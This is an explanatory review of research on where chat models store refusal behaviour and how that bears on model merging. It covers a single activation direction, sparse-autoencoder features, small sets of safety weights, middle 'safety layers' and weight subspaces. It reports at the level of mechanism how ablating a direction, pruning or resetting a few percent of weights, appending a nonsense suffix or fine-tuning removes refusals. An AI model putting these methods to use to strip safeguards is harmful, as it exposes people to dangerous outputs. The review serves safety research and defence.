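Editing a part of the model shows that the part controls refusal if the edit changes the refusal rate, the model still works, and a similar edit elsewhere has less effect. To show that the part is necessary for refusal, researchers have to remove it and find that the model no longer refuses any ordinary prompt. Showing that refusal is stored only in that part takes much more evidence, such as several independent searches that all find the same part, and evidence that the part only produces refusals.

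### One direction in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction in the activations that is strong when the model reads a harmful instruction and weak when it reads a harmless one. If x is the list of activations at some point in the text and r̂ is a list of length 1 that points along the refusal direction, the strength is

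$$s = \hat r \cdot x = \sum_j \hat r_j x_j$$

Erasing this direction from the activations made the models comply with most of 100 harmful instructions. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers with a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 marked safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

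This is very good evidence of control, because the effect works both ways and appears in all 13 models. The altered Llama 3 8B also repeated a refusal sentence when asked, so the effect doesn't come from suppressing certain words.

There is good evidence that refusal needs this direction, but there is an exception. With its default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of HarmBench requests after losing the direction. Qwen 72B, whose default prompt doesn't mention safety, gave harmful answers to 78.0%. The wording of the prompt doesn't fully explain the difference, because smaller Qwen models behaved much the same with Llama 2's prompt. Llama 2 seems to respond more to system prompts in general, and without the safety instructions, losing the direction made it far less safe too. So Llama 2 apparently has some way of avoiding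 harmful answers that doesn't depend on this direction.

The paper doesn't show that refusal is stored only in this direction, and some of its examples are evidence against that. When the researchers asked the altered Llama 3 8B which of five requests it should reject, it picked the same three as the original model, although its reasons no longer made sense. The model had therefore kept some knowledge of what to refuse. The direction also affects more than refusals. Removing it barely changed most general test scores, but all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which models may handle with some of the same caution.

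Weights in many layers can contribute to a direction in the activations, so the direction doesn't correspond to one place in the weights. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction, which normally focus on the harmful request. Adding a string of near-nonsense to the end of the prompt shifted their attention away from the request, and the direction became about as weak as it is for harmless requests. This result comes from one string and one small model, but it fits the comparison with a fuse, in which a signal from many sources passes through one point.

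Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and point out that the direction they found may represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

### The direction before chat training

Arditi and colleagues also looked for the refusal direction in four pretrained models. For each one, they took the direction from its chat version and measured its cosine similarity with the pretrained model's activations. The similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They conclude that chat training reuses a direction that pretraining had already produced.

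This part of the paper is correlational because Arditi and colleagues did not test whether adding or erasing the direction in the pretrained models changes their behavior. They also state that pretrained models do not refuse harmful requests, but several of the models discussed earlier do. One test would be to erase the direction from a pretrained model that refuses half of all harmful requests. If the refusals stopped, the whole mechanism, not just the signal, would predate chat training.

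If the pretrained and chat models' refusal directions overlap only partly, this finding is compatible with the earlier result for Gemma-2-9B, whose chat version kept refusing after it lost the pretrained model's direction. Suppose the cosine between the two directions is 0.6 (an invented number). Erasing the pretrained model's direction from an activation that lies along the chat model's direction then reduces its strength there by only 0.6² = 36%. The remaining 64% could easily be enough for the model to refuse.

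If chat training mostly connects an existing signal of harm to refusal, then the chat vector contains that connection and much less of the signal itself. A model merged back toward the pretrained model would still detect harm but refuse less often.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to separate those two steps in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set it has learned. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as drugs or violence.

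For each of seven categories of harm, Yeo and colleagues picked out features that lie close to the refusal direction and affect how the model begins its answer. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers called these "refusal features". They called those specific to some categories "harm features". Weakening the refusal features made the models comply more often than weakening the harm features did, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request.

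They then weakened only the harm features and observed the effect on the refusal features. As a control, they weakened a random set of a hundred times as many features. They also compared plainly worded harmful requests with disguised versions of them.

| Measurement | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall in refusal features after weakening** | | |
| Harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Random features | 5% | 19% |
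| **Fall in probability of opening with "I" after weakening** | | |
| Harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **Fall in refusal features when the request is in disguise** | | |
| Model complied | 73% | 40% |
| Model refused | 18% | 10% |
| **Fall in harm features when the request is in disguise** | | |
| Model complied | 49% | 10% |
| Model refused | 30% | 5% |

("I" is the usual first word of a refusal, as in "I cannot".)

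The harm features evidently feed into the refusal features, but the refusal features can weaken much more than the harm features, most clearly in Llama. When a disguised request succeeded, Llama's refusal features fell by 40% and its harm features by only 10%, so the model still detected much of the harm but didn't refuse. In Gemma, both fell substantially, so it's unclear whether the disguise hid the harm or blocked the response to it.

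The split is partly a product of the method, because Yeo and colleagues searched only among features near the refusal direction and would have missed any that represent harm quite differently. A feature that appears in every category could also represent harm in general. Their causal tests support the labels, but a cleaner test would use features that a separate experiment had already linked to recognizing harm.

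Other work suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Cao and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned chat models often refused less, but that a weighted sum of the activations could still pick out harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also treat harmfulness and refusal as separate directions.

The single direction may therefore be a sum of several features. Yeo and colleagues also used autoencoders that others had trained on the pretrained models' activations, and found that features from these autoencoders still controlled refusal in the chat models. This is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities that chat training reuses existing features, because it comes from an intervention.

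### A few percent of the weights

Merging changes a model's weights, so the most relevant searches are of the weights themselves. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat for its importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary instructions. One of their scores has the same form as LED-Merging's. They also split each table of weights into ranks, simple pieces that add up to the whole table, and looked for ranks that matter to refusals but not to ordinary answers.

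The paper reports that the parts critical for safety make up about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing such a part raised compliance with 100 harmful instructions from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

Wei and colleagues limited their search to removals of less than 3% of the weights and fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%. These figures are therefore upper limits on how much they had to remove and don't measure how much of the model refusal occupies. When they also used prompts and sampling methods designed to defeat refusals, removing less than 1% of the weights was enough.

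Accuracy can also stay above 50% when the model is considerably damaged. The six tests are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and random guessing would score about 37.5% on average, so a fall from 58% to 50% would remove nearly 40% of the model's margin over guessing. Wei and colleagues also measured compliance by keyword, so rambling answers counted as compliance. But one of the low-rank removals raised compliance to 71% while leaving accuracy at 58%, so general damage can't explain the whole effect.

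Wei and colleagues showed that the 3% of weights they isolated control refusal, and that the two models, as they stood, came close to needing those weights to refuse. Their other results suggest that refusal is not stored only there. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores, without sparing those needed for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%, roughly the level of guessing. The weights that matter most for refusing are therefore largely the ones the model needs for everything else. The 3% excludes those shared weights, so it leaves out much of what the model uses to refuse.

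Recognition of harm was also spread across much of Llama 2 7B. More than half of its 1,024 attention heads carried enough information to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the most accurate heads weakened refusals less than removing the isolated weights did.

Wei and colleagues then froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest of Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful instructions the model complied with afterwards.

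| Weights frozen (%) | After 10 examples (%) | After 50 examples (%) | After 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6 | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19.2 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.8 | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3 | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing the safety weights during fine-tuning helped preserve refusals a little after ten examples and hardly at all after a hundred, even with two thirds of the weights fixed. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. A simpler possibility is that the frozen weights work as before but receive different activations from the layers around them, and so no longer produce a refusal. Either way, a part can be necessary for refusal without being enough to preserve it, so a merge that leaves the "safety weights" unchanged may not preserve refusals.

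Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, find that safety neurons make up less than 1% of the model. This share is smaller than the one Wei and colleagues found, but the two aren't directly comparable because Wei and colleagues count a single weight as a neuron, while Zhao and colleagues count a whole row or column of a weight table.

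Each search selects different parts of the model depending on which harmful prompts it uses, which would not be expected if refusals occupied one fixed set of weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both searches with ten sets of prompts. They measured overlap as the number of parts that all ten searches selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. For Llama 2 7B and the score described above, the overlap was 29% to 42%, depending on how many weights they counted as important. It fell to between 17% and 24% when they excluded weights that also matter for ordinary instructions. With the same exclusion, the overlap for Zhao and colleagues' neurons in the same model fell from 62% to 16%.

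These overlaps are too low for refusals to be stored in one fixed set of weights, but they are far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common. The searches seem to find a shared core along with many weights whose selection depends on the prompts, and the core is smaller when it is limited to weights that serve only refusals.

### A block of middle layers

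In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) place the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in a few consecutive layers near the middle of the model. They compared the activations for pairs of prompts at each layer. In the first layers, a harmless and a harmful prompt were about as similar as two harmless prompts. A gap between the two kinds of pairs opened in the middle layers and then leveled off.

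*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* finds the edges of the block by strengthening or weakening the weights in a range of layers and counting how many of 731 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refuses. Baek's slides on the paper give the resulting ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 in Llama 2 7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. These blocks contain between 16% and 33% of each model's layers, so they are much larger than the parts examined in the searches for single weights.

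The gap shows where a model begins to process harmful requests differently, which isn't necessarily where refusal is determined or where the weights behind it are. A gap that appears at layer 6 depends on how the first five layers processed the text.

According to Baek, the pretrained models showed no such gap, which suggested that safety training creates the safety layers. Arditi and colleagues found that pretrained models already separate harmful from harmless prompts. The two results are compatible because two lists of activations can be very similar overall and still differ along one direction. In an invented example with two activations, a harmless prompt produces (10, −0.5) and a harmful one produces (10, 0.5). The second activation separates the prompts, but the cosine similarity between the lists is still 0.995. If training increases the difference to (10, −4) and (10, 4), the cosine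 drops to 0.72 and a gap appears, even though training has only amplified a distinction that was already there.

Li, Su and colleagues also tested the safety layers. The gap appeared in the same place in all four models for each of ten sets of harmful prompts, so it seems reliable, but the edges of the block did not replicate. When they strengthened Llama 2's layers and used GPT-4 to recognize refusals, refusals of harmless questions had several peaks, with the block ending at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29. Llama 3 had peaks at layers 13, 16 and 28, and the peaks moved when they changed the set of questions.

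Other studies also disagree about which layers matter. *Panacea* (2025), which proposes a defense against harmful fine-tuning, found that the early and middle layers of Llama 2 7B contributed most to safety, but it also discusses a study that ranks later layers above early ones. SafeMERGE selected about half of the altered weight tables, which is too many to settle the question. The middle of the network probably matters more than the ends, but the evidence doesn't support a sharp boundary.

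*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning preserved much more safety than full fine-tuning did. Zhao and colleagues also report that freezing the neurons they identified helps. Both results conflict with the table above, in which freezing two thirds of Llama 2's weights barely helped. One difference is that freezing a block of whole layers leaves no trainable weights in that block, whereas freezing scattered weights leaves trainable ones in every layer. The fine-tuning data and safety tests also differed. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the same model and fine-tuning on the same data would show how much the location matters.

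### Part of a safety vector

The evidence closest to merging comes from *LSSF*, a 2025 conference paper. Like RESTA, it repairs a fine-tuned model by adding a safety vector v, but it first discards part of the vector. For each table of weights, it computes

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha P v, \qquad P = U_r U_r^{\top}$$

The columns of U_r are the r directions in which the layer's output varies most while the safe model is refusing 128 harmful prompts. Multiplying by P keeps the part of v that acts along those directions, and α sets its strength. (The full method also gives extra weight to the strongest directions.)

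The method chooses r separately for each table. If σ_i is the size of the variation along direction i, then

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \frac{\sum_{i \le r} p_i \log p_i}{\sum_{i \le n} p_i \log p_i} > \eta$$

The first expression is the share of the variation along direction i. The second adds directions until they account for more than a share η of the total entropy, which measures how widely the variation is spread.

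The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning had removed most of their refusals. Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers were safe, so the paper's "refusal rates" are the share of answers judged safe. The table shows these rates for CatQA. The task score is accuracy for the two classification tasks (news and web questions) and similarity to reference answers for the medical task.

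| Model and task | Fine-tuned: safe (%) | Fine-tuned: task score | RESTA: safe (%) | RESTA: task score | LSSF: safe (%) | LSSF: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 19 | 91 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen, web questions | 12 | 68 | 81 | 63 | 99 | 68 |
| Qwen, medical | 15 | 44 | 95 | 34 | 95 | 42 |
| Llama, news | 12 | 86 | 72 | 69 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama, web questions | 12 | 63 | 62 | 25 | 99 | 64 |
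| Llama, medical | 12 | 44 | 97 | 18 | 99 | 42 |

On Llama, adding the whole vector greatly lowered task scores, while adding only the selected part barely changed them and made the model safer. On the news task with Qwen, the two methods worked equally well.

A second experiment started from an undamaged Llama 3.1 8B. Further safety training raised its safe-output rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but its instruction-following score fell from 81.7% to 35.0%. Adding only the selected part of that weight change gave the same 98% and an instruction-following score of 81.9%. Much of the weight change therefore seems to have been unnecessary for the safer answers and harmful to instruction following. In their work on LoX, Perin and colleagues similarly found that a few pieces of the safety change in each weight matrix were enough to make their models' answers safer.

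Both experiments show that a small part of a safety vector can be enough to restore safe answers, but not that it is necessary, and neither measured refusals of harmless requests. The directions in U_r also aren't specific to refusals. They describe everything the layer does while it writes a refusal, including producing grammatical English, and *LSSF* doesn't exclude the directions that ordinary answers use, whereas Wei and colleagues did. Adding weight changes along these directions left general scores intact, but this doesn't test whether the directions form a separate safety subspace.

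The selected part may not always be small, either. In another invented example, one direction holds 90% of a layer's variation and ten others hold 1% each. The main direction accounts for about 17% of the entropy, so with η = 0.8 the rule keeps nine of the eleven directions.

Adding the discarded part of the vector, v − Pv, at a matching size would directly test whether the selected directions matter more for refusal than the rest. If the discarded part restored few refusals, that would be evidence that they do. If it worked nearly as well as the selected part, *LSSF* would resemble Kasliwal and colleagues' result with Gemma, where the choice of parts hardly affected how many harmful requests the model refused.

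## Evidence against a separate safety region in the weights

If safety training occupied its own region of the weights, a merge could keep the model's refusals by leaving that region unchanged. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights and didn't find one. The directions in which instruction tuning had changed the weights most made later training more effective, but they did so for training on mathematics as well as for training on harmful answers.

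### Splitting a weight change into directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested two candidates for the safety region. They derived one from the chat vector and the other from the weight change they produced by training pretrained models on answers that the BeaverTails dataset labels safe. As in LoX, they used singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into components ordered by size. The output directions of the k largest components form the candidate subspace.

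Any later weight change D then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

$$D = P_k D + (I - P_k)\,D, \qquad P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}$$

The columns of U_k are the k directions, and I is the table that leaves everything unchanged. Multiplying by P_k is called projection. In an example with invented numbers, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and each row holds the weights behind one output:

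$$\text{instruction tuning: } \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{later fine-tuning: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Instruction tuning changed the first output most, so for k = 1 the subspace is that output alone. Projection keeps the top row of the fine-tuning change and sets the bottom row to zero. The top row has 5/21, or 24%, of the change's squared size, a share that Ponkshe and colleagues call the energy. In a real layer, each direction mixes thousands of outputs, but the arithmetic is the same.

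Any k directions capture some of an update, so the experiments used two controls. One used k directions chosen at random from all those in the chat vector. The other used the k leading directions of a matrix of random numbers.

### Keeping only the part inside the subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each instruction-tuned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini rated answers to harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows results for the chat vector with k at a quarter of its maximum. The control columns list the random choice from the chat vector first and the random table second.

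| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Leading quarter (%) | Controls (%) | Whole update (%) | Harm before | Leading quarter | Controls | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47 | 53 | 50, 50 | 61 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66, 1.65 | 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 64 | 63, 63 | 72 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.55, 1.50 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 74 | 75, 75 | 81 | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44, 1.40 | 2.12 |
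| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 21 | 16, 17 | 36 | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11, 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 24 | 23, 23 | 30 | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91, 1.91 | 3.41 |

The leading directions captured no more energy from either update than the controls did, but what they captured usually had more effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading quarter raised accuracy by 8 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the controls, and raised the harm score by 0.49, compared with 0.31 or 0.25. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behavior is generally sensitive to these directions, which amplify both useful and harmful learning.

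"Alike" may be too strong. In Llama 2 7B, the leading quarter produced 36% of the harmful update's full effect, and each control produced 10%. For mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. In four of the five models, the leading directions exceeded the controls by more on harm than on mathematics, and in the fifth the two margins were similar. The accuracy differences are a few points and partly noise, so this is weak evidence at most. The data are compatible with some safety-specific structure in the leading directions, but not with a region that affects only safety.

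The Qwen results are also weaker evidence than the Llama ones. Harmful fine-tuning raised the Qwen scores by less than one point on a 1-to-5 scale. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, a difference of 0.1 would come from 2.5% of the prompts. Qwen 7B scored only 1.90 before instruction tuning, so there was little safety training to find, whereas instruction tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 4.27 to 1.74.

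The second candidate was a poor test for a different reason. It was the weight change from Ponkshe and colleagues' own safety tuning of Llama 2, which produced too little refusal to be a good place to look for a refusal region. The tuned model still scored 3.54, about twice as high as Meta's chat model.

The projection may also discard more than intended. Keeping 99% of the directions should reproduce nearly the whole update, but Qwen 7B reached only 77% accuracy instead of 81%, losing more than half of its gain. This may be because the chat vector's directions can't cover all the outputs of a table that has more outputs than inputs. The controls have the same limitation, so the comparison with them is still fair.

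### Removing that part from a contaminated update

In a second experiment, closer to what a defender would want to do, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful answers into the mathematics data, fine-tuned on the mixture, and removed the part of the update that lay inside the candidate subspace. The harm score and accuracy fell together, whereas the harm score would have fallen faster if the harm were concentrated in that subspace. Removing the leading directions lowered harm about as much as removing random ones did, but lowered accuracy more.

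The published tables for this experiment are confusing because their captions describe keeping the part of the update inside the subspace. The scores also rise with k, whereas removing more of the update should lower them. If the captions are right, the tables still support the conclusion. Keeping half of the leading directions raised Qwen 3B from 61% accuracy and a harm score of 1.47 to 65% and 1.69, while the controls reached 64% and about 1.6. For Llama 2, the leading directions and one of the controls have identical harm scores at all five values of k, which may be a copying error.

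Other checks support the result. In the two smaller Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed within about a point and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%, so projection hadn't simply damaged the models or made them overcautious. Safety and learning also remained linked when projection was applied to one layer at a time, in ten layers of the smallest Qwen, and when the weight experiments were repeated on a Llama model that had learned safety through direct preference optimisation.

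Ponkshe and colleagues infer that subspace-based defenses face a strict trade-off between safety and usefulness. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) provides evidence against this as a general rule. Its defense also uses subspaces, but builds them from the model's activations. Adding one of its projections lowered a harmfulness score from 52.0 to 3.6, while task accuracy fell only from 28.6% to 28.0%. The trade-off may be specific to the leading directions of the weight change.

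### Comparing updates and activations

The first two experiments could have missed a safety region outside the leading directions of the chat vector. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared whole updates with each other, using a measure of overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The columns of Q₁ are the k₁ leading directions of one update, and those of Q₂ are the k₂ leading directions of the other. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other.

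Instruction tuning adds refusals and harmful fine-tuning removes them. If both acted on one safety region, those two updates should overlap most. They did not in any layer of the five models. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update. Every pair of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would.

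Differences in training could explain the first result. The mathematics and harmful updates came from short fine-tuning runs with the same settings and starting weights, while the chat vector came from the developer's much longer training. The second result is harder to explain this way, because the safety and harmful examples both came from BeaverTails and should have had more in common with each other than with mathematics.

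However, measuring overlap could miss a narrow safety region among all the directions that reflect topic, style and format. Two subspaces of 100 directions each that share exactly one direction have an overlap of 0.01.

The fourth experiment applied the same measure to activations from mathematics problems and two collections of harmful text, with 5,000 prompts from each source. The two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics. But this test could miss a refusal direction. Suppose that along some direction every harmless prompt has strength −1 and every harmful prompt has strength +1. The strength separates the two sets perfectly, but both sets lie on the same line, so their overlap is 1.

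Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusals in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that some subspace holds only safety and survives further training. They point out that all their tests are linear, so a region with a more complicated shape could exist.

Li and colleagues came to a similar view by repeating searches with ten sets of prompts. One of these searches looked for safety weights in low-rank updates. The ten regions it found shared 39% of their weights in Llama 3 8B, 45% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 1% in Mistral 7B. Excluding the weights that also serve ordinary requests reduced the overlap to 8%, 9% and 0.1%.

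### One direction from many small changes

A model can have a single refusal direction in its activations even if no region of its weights is reserved for refusal, because its layers add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. If x is the total that reaches layer ℓ, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its MLP, a block that processes each token separately. As *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) explains, whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers. The strength along the refusal direction is therefore a sum of contributions from the whole depth of the model.

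Imagine a model with 32 layers (all numbers invented). On a harmful prompt, instruction tuning changes each layer's output by a vector of length 1. Only 0.03 of that lies along the refusal direction, and the rest points in unrelated directions. By the last layer, the strength along the refusal direction has grown by

$$32 \times 0.03 = 0.96$$

In any one layer, the refusal part has only 0.09% of the energy (0.03² = 0.0009). If the weight changes have similar proportions, a method that ranks directions by size will miss the refusal part in every layer.

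The unrelated parts build up more slowly than the refusal part because they partly cancel. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.016 along any given direction, and 32 such components add up to about 0.09. The refusal part is only about twice as large as this noise in one layer but more than ten times as large after 32 layers.

In earlier work on toxicity, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found that preference training changed GPT-2's weights very little, but the small changes accumulated and moved the residual stream away from regions that trigger toxic output. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that reducing the activation of the neurons most associated with toxicity explained only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*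 (2024) reports that the effect of safety fine-tuning on activations for unsafe prompts grows steadily with depth. This would happen if each layer added its own contribution, but later layers could also be amplifying changes made by earlier ones.

The best evidence on refusals comes from Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*. They fine-tuned pretrained models on each of eight subjects, such as medicine and law, once with safety examples mixed in and once without. The difference between the two versions' weights is the change that made that subject's model safe. In Qwen 2.5 7B, these changes were almost perpendicular across subjects, with an average cosine of 0.028.

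Arazzi and colleagues then trained a second network to convert unsafe weight changes into safer ones, and applied it to a fine-tuned model that it hadn't been trained on. The activations' strength along a refusal direction taken from the pretrained model rose by 36.7 on harmful prompts and by 6.1 on harmless questions about the subject. So weight changes that differ a lot between subjects seem to push the activations the same way. This evidence is indirect, because the activation figures come from the network's correction rather than from the eight safety changes themselves.

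The cosine of 0.028 is small but doesn't rule out shared structure. Two vectors have that cosine if each has about 17% of its length along a common direction and the rest is unrelated. Training noise also lowers the cosine. Fine-tuning twice on the same subject with different random seeds would measure that effect, but Arazzi and colleagues don't report this control. A single RESTA vector restored many refusals in models fine-tuned on five different datasets, although Arazzi and colleagues argue that no fixed correction can make every model safe. In the 32-layer example, a correction only has to raise the total along the refusal direction, so it doesn't have to match the original weight change.

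Real contributions are much more uneven than 0.03 per layer. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each attention block and MLP adds to the refusal direction in four chat models. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions, while MLPs made smaller ones spread over many layers. In Qwen3 4B, two of the MLPs worked against the refusal direction.

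Siu and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of components that would be enough to control refusals. Depending on the model, the set contained 28% to 48% of the components up to the layer where they measured the direction. Intervening on this set had 88% to 101% of the effect of intervening on the whole stream, although the set supplied only 50% to 63% of the direction. They conclude that refusal is not diffuse. This is a fair correction to the toy model, but a third of the components is still a large part of a network. Their measurements also include what pretraining contributed to the direction, not only what instruction tuning changed.

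### What this predicts for merging

If refusals depend on a sum like this, diluting the chat vector should weaken them gradually. Keeping half of it in the 32-layer example lowers the strength from 0.96 to 0.48. Suppose the strength needed to trigger a refusal is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 across harmful prompts. The refusal rate then falls from 100% to just under half, even though each prompt has a sharp threshold. Many merges with specialist models give safe answers at intermediate rates, which fits this explanation.

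It also means that protecting any single layer has little effect. Leaving one layer undiluted raises the strength only from 0.48 to 0.495, and leaving eight undiluted raises it to 0.60. Protection works somewhat better when contributions are uneven. If one component supplied 0.30 of the 0.96, protecting it alone would bring the strength to 0.63.

Results from Qwen 2.5 1.5B are consistent with this. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that switching off any single attention head left refusals intact, as did switching off all the attention in a middle layer. Switching off attention in the first layer stopped the refusals, but only because the model then wrote gibberish.

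Two observations would count against the sum explanation. The first is that a merged model still refuses as often as before, across different languages and kinds of harm, when a single layer or a small fixed set of weights keeps its instruction-tuned values and everything else is diluted. The second is that the strength of the refusal direction stays level as the chat vector shrinks, then suddenly collapses. None of the merging studies described so far measured either.

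### Signs of a smaller region

How concentrated refusal looks in the weights depends partly on how one describes them. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B on an ordinary task while freezing the weights that mattered most for safety. They then rewrote each weight matrix in terms of directions that are active while the model refuses, and froze the most important coefficients instead. The table shows the average harmfulness across four kinds of harmful prompt.

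| What they froze | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4 |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4 |
| 10% of the rewritten coefficients | 14.7 |

Each rewritten coefficient combines many of the original weights, so a refusal mechanism can involve nearly every weight in a layer and still be compact in the right coordinates. The 32-layer example has this property too, since each layer's contribution lies along one direction. Ponkshe and colleagues used different coordinates, ranking directions by how much instruction tuning had changed them, so the two results don't contradict each other.

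*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) places alignment in a small subspace of the weights. In its theory, ordinary fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to this subspace, but the curvature of the loss bends the path into it. Protecting the subspace at the start of training would then not be enough. Merging avoids this problem because the weight changes are finished before the merge, so one can check directly whether they enter the subspace.

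*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a small region. The study searched the difference between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version for the part responsible for refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, resetting 1% of the weights to their pretrained values raised a harmfulness score from 2.6 to 84.0. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%, and instruction following from 74.7% to 71.7%. Refusals also largely disappeared on a second set of harmful prompts not used in the search. In Llama 3.2 1B, resetting 2% of the weights had a similar effect.

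This result is hard to reconcile with the view that safety and general learning are inseparable in the weights. It also counts against the view that every layer contributes equally, because undoing 1% of a sum of equal contributions would hardly change the total. But 1% of this model is about 80 million weights, and refusals may be stored elsewhere even if changing those weights can stop them. The search may have succeeded where ranking directions by size failed because it targeted the effect on refusals directly.

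A merging experiment could test whether protecting the same 1% of weights is enough to preserve refusals. It would keep those weights at their instruction-tuned values, halve the rest of the chat vector, and compare the result with an ordinary half-strength merge and with one that protects a random 1%. If only the model with the original 1% protected still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, there would be a small region worth protecting during merging.
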